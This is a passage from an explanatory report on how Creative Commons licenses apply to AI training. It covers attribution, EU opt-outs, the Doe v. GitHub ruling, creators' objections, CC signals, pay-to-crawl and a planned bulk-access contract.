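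A link to a dataset may satisfy that standard, but it gives a creator very little recognition. People using an image generator wouldn't come across one photographer's name in a list as long as LAION's. A developer that keeps its sources secret can't offer even a link. Jones-Reid could not see how a language model would cite the hundreds of thousands of works behind a single sentence, and concluded that BY offers authors little protection. On CC's reading of the law, a developer owes credit only if it shares the work or an adaptation, so credit often isn't required.

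### Whether a license can serve as an EU opt-out

To opt out of the EU's general mining exception, a copyright holder must have "expressly reserved" the use. It is hard to read an NC license as reserving commercial mining, because the licenses do not mention mining and generally do not apply where a copyright exception permits the use. A separate machine-readable opt-out is much safer.

Szkalej and Senftleben see a dilemma for CC, since its licenses are designed to leave exceptions intact and an opt-out removes one. They still consider the opt-out legitimate because the directive itself made this exception conditional. They suggest that copyright holders could opt out and then offer a new license that allows training if the developer shares the model on the same terms.

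With the existing licenses, the effect of an opt-out would depend on the work's license, since the developer could no longer rely on the mining exception. A company would need separate permission to train commercially on a BY-NC work. For a BY work, the opt-out would achieve little because the license already permits the copying. Under either license, scientific research organizations could still mine the work, as they have their own exception that copyright holders cannot opt out of.

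Spichtinger notes that the EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect opt-outs, even if the providers are based outside Europe. The Act gives opt-outs regulatory backing that CC license terms do not have on their own.

### Doe v. GitHub

There appears to be no copyright suit over CC-licensed training data that would settle these disputes. Guadamuz observed in 2023 that CC works had led to very few lawsuits of any kind in about 20 years. The closest test concerns open-source software, whose licenses often impose similar conditions.

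In 2022 a group of programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot, a coding tool trained on public GitHub projects. The programmers had published code on GitHub under licenses that typically require anyone who copies it to include the author's name, the copyright notice and the license. They alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code almost word for word without any of this information. When the case reached the appeals court, three claims remained, two for breach of contract and one under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing or altering such information in certain circumstances.

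Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the claim under the Act but let the claims for breach of the open-source licenses go ahead, according to National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*. The programmers appealed the dismissal and lost on 16 September 2026. Judge Eric Miller explained in the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) that, on the programmers' own allegations, Copilot creates new works that never contained the information, rather than stripping it from an existing copy.

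The programmers also argued that the companies had violated the Act at the input stage. The court declined to consider this argument because they had not raised it properly or, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, had not given sufficient notice of it. The court did not rule on whether the training was lawful, so the headline "saves AI Training" in CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) overstates the result. CCIA, a trade group that filed a brief supporting the companies, acknowledges that the decision is no blanket defense for code written by AI.

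The appeal did not concern the contract claims, which are more relevant to open licenses. A victory for the programmers on those claims would suggest that AI developers can owe damages for ignoring license conditions, but it might not help people who license their work under CC. Every CC license has a clause exempting uses that copyright exceptions allow, which the MIT license, a common software license, lacks. A developer whose training was fair use could cite that clause to argue that it had not breached the license.

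### Choosing a license

Authors continue to ask whether an NC or ND license will keep their work out of training. In an extract published by Library Learning Space (2025), Martin Paul Eve, who works on the Knowledge Commons project at Michigan State University, described "an influx of questions" about this. He thinks legal protection for academic work is unlikely to arrive. He sees great value in ShareAlike, but mainly as a way to stop large publishers from putting adapted open material into closed books.

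Since at least May 2025, CC has advised against choosing a stricter license to prevent AI training. In *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* (2025), CC warned that a restrictive license may prevent sharing the author wants, such as translation, without blocking training. CC later reviewed its general advice to choose the most flexible license that meets the author's goals. In *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, Harris (2026) acknowledged that CC had developed this advice for reuse by people, but reported that it still holds.

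The guidance is sound for ND. An ND license stops a teacher from publishing a translation, but on CC's own analysis it does not stop a company from copying the work for training. The case against NC is weaker, because NC preserves a claim against commercial developers wherever no exception applies. A photographer who sells commercial rights may find that claim worth keeping. An academic who mainly wants readers gets less from it, and NC may keep the work out of a commercially published textbook. CC accepts that some people need a stricter license, but it says in its *CC License Guidance* that the only way to guarantee no AI use at all is not to share the work.

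## Creators' objections and the search for rules outside copyright

Many people who had shared work under CC licenses objected when they learned how little control the licenses gave them over training. Most of their complaints were about fairness rather than law, and CC came to share several of them. In 2023, CC was exploring ways for creators to make voluntary requests. By November 2026, it was preparing a contract that would require AI developers to contribute something in return.

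### What creators objected to

One complaint was that people who shared their work openly had no idea it would supply a new industry. Salvaggio (2023), an artist, had long promoted CC licenses and assured students that they kept control of work they shared. In *A New Contract for Artists in the Age of Generative AI*, he wrote that few people could have anticipated, even five years earlier, that companies would build commercial image generators from shared work. He expected people to share less if every picture they posted helped to automate their own work.

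Creative Commons (2024) conceded in a position paper for an internet standards workshop that most people who share openly "could not have anticipated" how machines would use their works. But open licenses have always allowed uses that the author didn't think of. Creative Commons (2023) had argued in its August post on preference signals that bans on particular uses tend to block valuable ones too, so allowing the good uses means accepting some unwelcome ones. This argument is convincing for a textbook that someone translates without asking, but less so for an illustrator whose pictures help to train a competitor.

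Another complaint was that AI companies take from the commons and give nothing back. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use and Protect the Commons*, argue that websites used to supply content in exchange for acknowledgment and visitors, and that this bargain has broken down. Publishers are responding with lawsuits, paywalls and blocking. Such restrictions have side effects. According to Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026), news sites that block AI crawlers also block archivists, and X's charges for data access hurt researchers.

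Some authors wanted CC to write a new license term. Tantek Çelik, a web developer who has used CC licenses for decades, proposed "CC-NT", for "no training", in 2024. He reasoned that if a license can forbid commercial use, it can also forbid training. Under CC's analysis, the new term, like NC, would not bind a developer whose copying falls under an exception. Çelik hoped that operators of well-behaved crawlers would respect it anyway, so the term would be partly a public request.

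Creative Commons (CC) considered changing its licenses but decided against it for the time being. In its *Update on CC Signals*, published in April 2026, CC explained that the licenses deliberately don't restrict uses that copyright leaves free, and that people depend on their standard terms. CC also doubted that any change could satisfy everyone. Some of its supporters see any tool for controlling uses outside copyright as a betrayal, while others see such a tool as essential.

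In a GitHub thread called *CC license is fundamentally incompatible with generative AI*, one critic came close to accusing CC of siding with the AI companies, writing that it should not "willfully participate" in finding ways around the protections its own licenses offer. CC replied that the licenses are "not an effective tool" for preventing or restricting training, and that this was why it wanted a new framework to work alongside them. CC's reading of the law benefits AI companies, but also the researchers and libraries that rely on the same exceptions.

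CC's other usual reply was that copyright is the wrong tool for these grievances. It said so in 2019 about privacy, research ethics and surveillance, in response to IBM's use of Flickr photos, and said much the same in 2023 about artists' jobs. The argument is reasonable, but CC had no better tool to offer at that point.

### Voluntary requests

The August 2023 post, which Stihler may have written, explored the possibility of preference signals that would not be conditions of the license. The idea had come up repeatedly in CC's consultations, partly because creators' wishes varied so much. Some people, for instance, distinguished between software that helps an artist edit a picture and software that generates competing pictures, or between a parody and a commercial attempt to pass as the artist.

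Some systems already let creators ask that their work not be used for AI training. Spawning, a company that makes tools for artists, let them check whether their work was in the LAION dataset and ask for it to be excluded. Stability AI had begun to act on those requests. Adobe had created a "Do Not Train" tag for files made with some of its software.

CC was still wary of signals. People who would otherwise stop publishing might keep sharing if they could attach a request, but if most of them used signals only to refuse, CC feared "a net loss for the commons". AI systems could no longer draw on large areas of human knowledge, and artists might find it harder to work in an existing style. CC also did not know who should set a signal when the artist no longer owned the copyright. It concluded that signals could be only one part of the answer.

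### The Mexico City principles and vote

The workshop before CC's summit in October 2023 produced a broader set of proposals. Sean Flynn, who directs a program on intellectual property and the public interest at American University, was consulted on the draft and published comments on each of the seven principles.

| Principle in the workshop statement, shortened | Flynn's comment |
|---|---|
| The law should leave room to study existing works, including by machine | Welcomes it |
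| Creators should be able to state preferences about training, but the law should go no further than an opt-out | Doubts that CC should endorse opt-outs |
| Other laws should probably deal with privacy and likeness | Perhaps outside CC's expertise |
| Communities should be able to grant or revoke permission to train on traditional knowledge | Agrees that their rights deserve protection |
| The law must allow noncommercial training in the public interest | Useful, but scientific and commercial research are hard to separate |
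| Developers should share the benefits with everyone who contributes to the commons | A new principle for CC, apart from ShareAlike |
| Governments should invest in public computing and training data | Probably beneficial, but CC should focus on open licenses |

The second principle was a compromise. Creative Commons published the group's reasoning that requiring consent would make much of the commons unavailable, because copyright lasts so long and nobody actively manages most works. Flynn thought even opt-outs might go too far. He warned that building them into CC's licenses could undermine CC's own rule about exceptions.

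The statement also noted that organized copyright holders were demanding "credit, consent, and compensation". Flynn replied that they were taking for granted that copyright gives owners any control over training copies, which policymakers still have to decide. He also disputed the statement's comparison of AI training to colonial extraction. He argued that a programmer in a poorer country needs a large, free commons even more than a big company does, because global media companies do not lower their license fees to match local budgets. This is a good argument against charging everyone, but it doesn't show that the largest developers should pay nothing, and Flynn did not claim that.

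At the summit, CC used Pol.is to ask participants how it should respond to training on CC-licensed work. Pol.is is an online tool that shows people short statements to vote on and groups those who voted alike. According to Creative Commons' *What does the CC Community Think about Regulating Generative AI?*, 25 people cast 604 votes on about 33 statements, some written by the organizers and some by participants. Everyone rejected the statement that CC should stay out of AI policy.

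Beyond that they split into three groups. The largest, with 36% of voters (about nine people), wanted CC to pursue almost every available option, including lobbying, new licenses for models and attribution laws. Another 32% (about eight people) cared most about traditional knowledge and a fair distribution of profits. The third group, with 16% (about four people), wanted CC to keep to its existing expertise and develop preference signals, and was the only one to support noncommercial training in the public interest. CC acknowledged that the sample was too small to speak for its community, whose Slack workspace alone had more than 22,000 members, and that Americans and Europeans were probably overrepresented. The vote is therefore useful mainly for identifying the disagreements CC would face.

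### CC signals and paid crawling

CC announced its own preference signals on 25 June 2025. They would let a library or other organization with a large collection attach conditions that software can read. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the options included money or in-kind help for creators, a contribution to the wider "ecosystem", and a rule that only open-source models could use the material. Credit was another option. CC said in *Introducing CC Signals* (2025) that some signals might be legally binding and others would rest on norms. Sarah Hinchliff Pearson, CC's general counsel, argued that one person's preference is "inconsequential in the machine age" but that many people together could demand better terms.

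Critics quickly pointed out that no signal simply refused AI training. Creative Commons replied a week later in *Why CC Signals* (2025) that people who want to opt out fully do not need a CC signal, because the project is for those who want to keep sharing on certain terms. CC acknowledged that many creators felt betrayed and said it also saw current AI practices as a threat to the commons. It still did not want stronger copyright, which it said "will not get us there" and should not.

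A more practical problem came up in the GitHub thread. If an author publishes under BY-SA and the hosting site then signals that crawlers may use everything freely, it is unclear which statement a developer should follow. CC had designed the signals for whoever holds a collection, so they could give a platform more say than the people who wrote its contents.

Creative Commons had planned to release an early version in November 2025, but in December it reported two experiments instead. One would use Mozilla's platform for sharing datasets to test signals with some legal force. The other would build contributions to the commons into RSL, a standard that lets websites publish licensing terms for machines.

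That month CC also gave qualified support to "pay-to-crawl" systems, which automatically charge software for access to a website. *Where CC Stands on Pay-to-Crawl* argued that such charges could help independent sites cover their costs and keep material public that might otherwise go behind a paywall. CC also feared that copyright holders would overcharge, that the payment companies would become powerful gatekeepers, and that researchers and libraries would lose access. It therefore proposed that hosting companies should not switch the charges on by default, and that sites should be able to slow heavy traffic without blocking it.

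Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, thought the dangers CC had listed made pay-to-crawl systems plainly bad and that CC's principles had no chance of protecting an open web. But one of those principles limits the damage considerably. CC said that ignoring such a system should not by itself make an otherwise lawful use illegal. If courts accepted that view, a company could refuse to pay and still rely on fair use, so the principle that protects researchers would also weaken a website's control over commercial developers.

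### What changed in 2026

Pearson made the sharpest break with CC's earlier attitude in a talk published on 12 February 2026 as *How to Keep the Internet Human*. The open movement began by fighting copyright that was too strong. For machine reuse, she argued, copyright is now too weak, which "guts the CC licenses" of any power to prevent unwanted uses. She added that this was by design. Pearson had worked on the legal team that created version 4.0 of the licenses.

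She did not conclude that copyright should expand. In a footnote, she wrote that it is "rightly" a poor means of controlling machine reuse, since nobody should own facts and ideas. She objected to the assumption that developers owe nothing for what they may lawfully take. She wanted rules on credit, giving back, paying for the production of knowledge, and harmful uses. To keep such rules from multiplying, she proposed asking whether each one concentrates or spreads power.

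In April, CC announced that it was redesigning CC signals. People it had consulted consistently said that signals without enforcement do not shift power. Some evidence supports their view. Macpherson and Tumadóttir cite a TollBit report that 30% of web scraping violates robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers should avoid on a site. TollBit sells pay-to-crawl services, so it has an interest in showing that voluntary rules fail, but even a much lower figure would be a problem for a system that depends on developers' goodwill.

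In its May 2026 plan, CC treated attribution as a requirement, which had been optional in the original signals. CC would first demonstrate attribution in systems that look up documents before answering, because these can identify their sources. It also supported narrow opt-outs with protection for research, education and preservation, and proposed wording for them to the body that sets basic internet standards. It would also develop a legal tool that lets libraries, archives and similar institutions set conditions on access to their collections. Downes (2026) objected that CC was now "locking down content" and would do better to work on free language models that anyone could use.

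CC's reading of the law stayed much the same. In April it said that broad exceptions in some countries make training on CC-licensed works lawful whatever the license says. Tumadóttir was a little more cautious in September, writing in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026) that exceptions in many jurisdictions "may permit certain" training uses. In November, after the appeals court ruled against ROSS, Creative Commons' *CC Signals* page still said that many forms of AI use fall outside copyright in many jurisdictions.

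CC changed its view of what developers owe and how to make them provide it. In 2023 it already accepted that copyright could not settle every ethical question, but it worried most about restricting reuse too much. Tumadóttir now wants a path between "a free-for-all" and closing off access, and she is willing to look for enforceable conditions outside copyright.

### The planned contract

The first such tool is a standard contract that an institution would offer to developers who want bulk access to a collection, for example by downloading a dataset or connecting their software directly. The developer's obligations would come from the contract, so they would not depend on whether training needs copyright permission. Creative Commons' *Advancing CC Signals* (2026) says that any organization providing bulk access could use the contract, however its material is licensed.

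This fits awkwardly with CC's position on paid crawling. A developer that signed the contract and broke it could be liable for a use that copyright law allows, because it would have agreed to the conditions in return for access. CC also said in May that it would exempt public-interest uses entirely. Creative Commons' *Takeaways from a London Workshop on CC Signals* reported in July that some experts at the workshop still opposed the move toward enforceable tools. In response, CC planned to test the tools with a few institutions first, to limit any unintended harm.

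On 2 and 3 November 2026, CC discussed the contract in Chicago with representatives of the Wikimedia Foundation, Cambridge University Press and Assessment, MIT Open Learning, the Munch Museum and others. It plans to release a version for public testing in early 2027. Because current language models generally cannot trace an answer to a particular training source, CC is also reconsidering what credit should mean and has introduced a concept called "SourceConnection".

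A contract binds only those who accept it, so it doesn't bind a developer that scrapes a museum's public pages or gets the same files from someone else. The contract will therefore work best where bulk access is much more convenient than scraping, or where the collection is hard to find elsewhere. It is less useful to an illustrator with a small personal website, who has no bulk access to sell. For creators like that, CC's plan still depends on opt-outs that developers respect or the law enforces.
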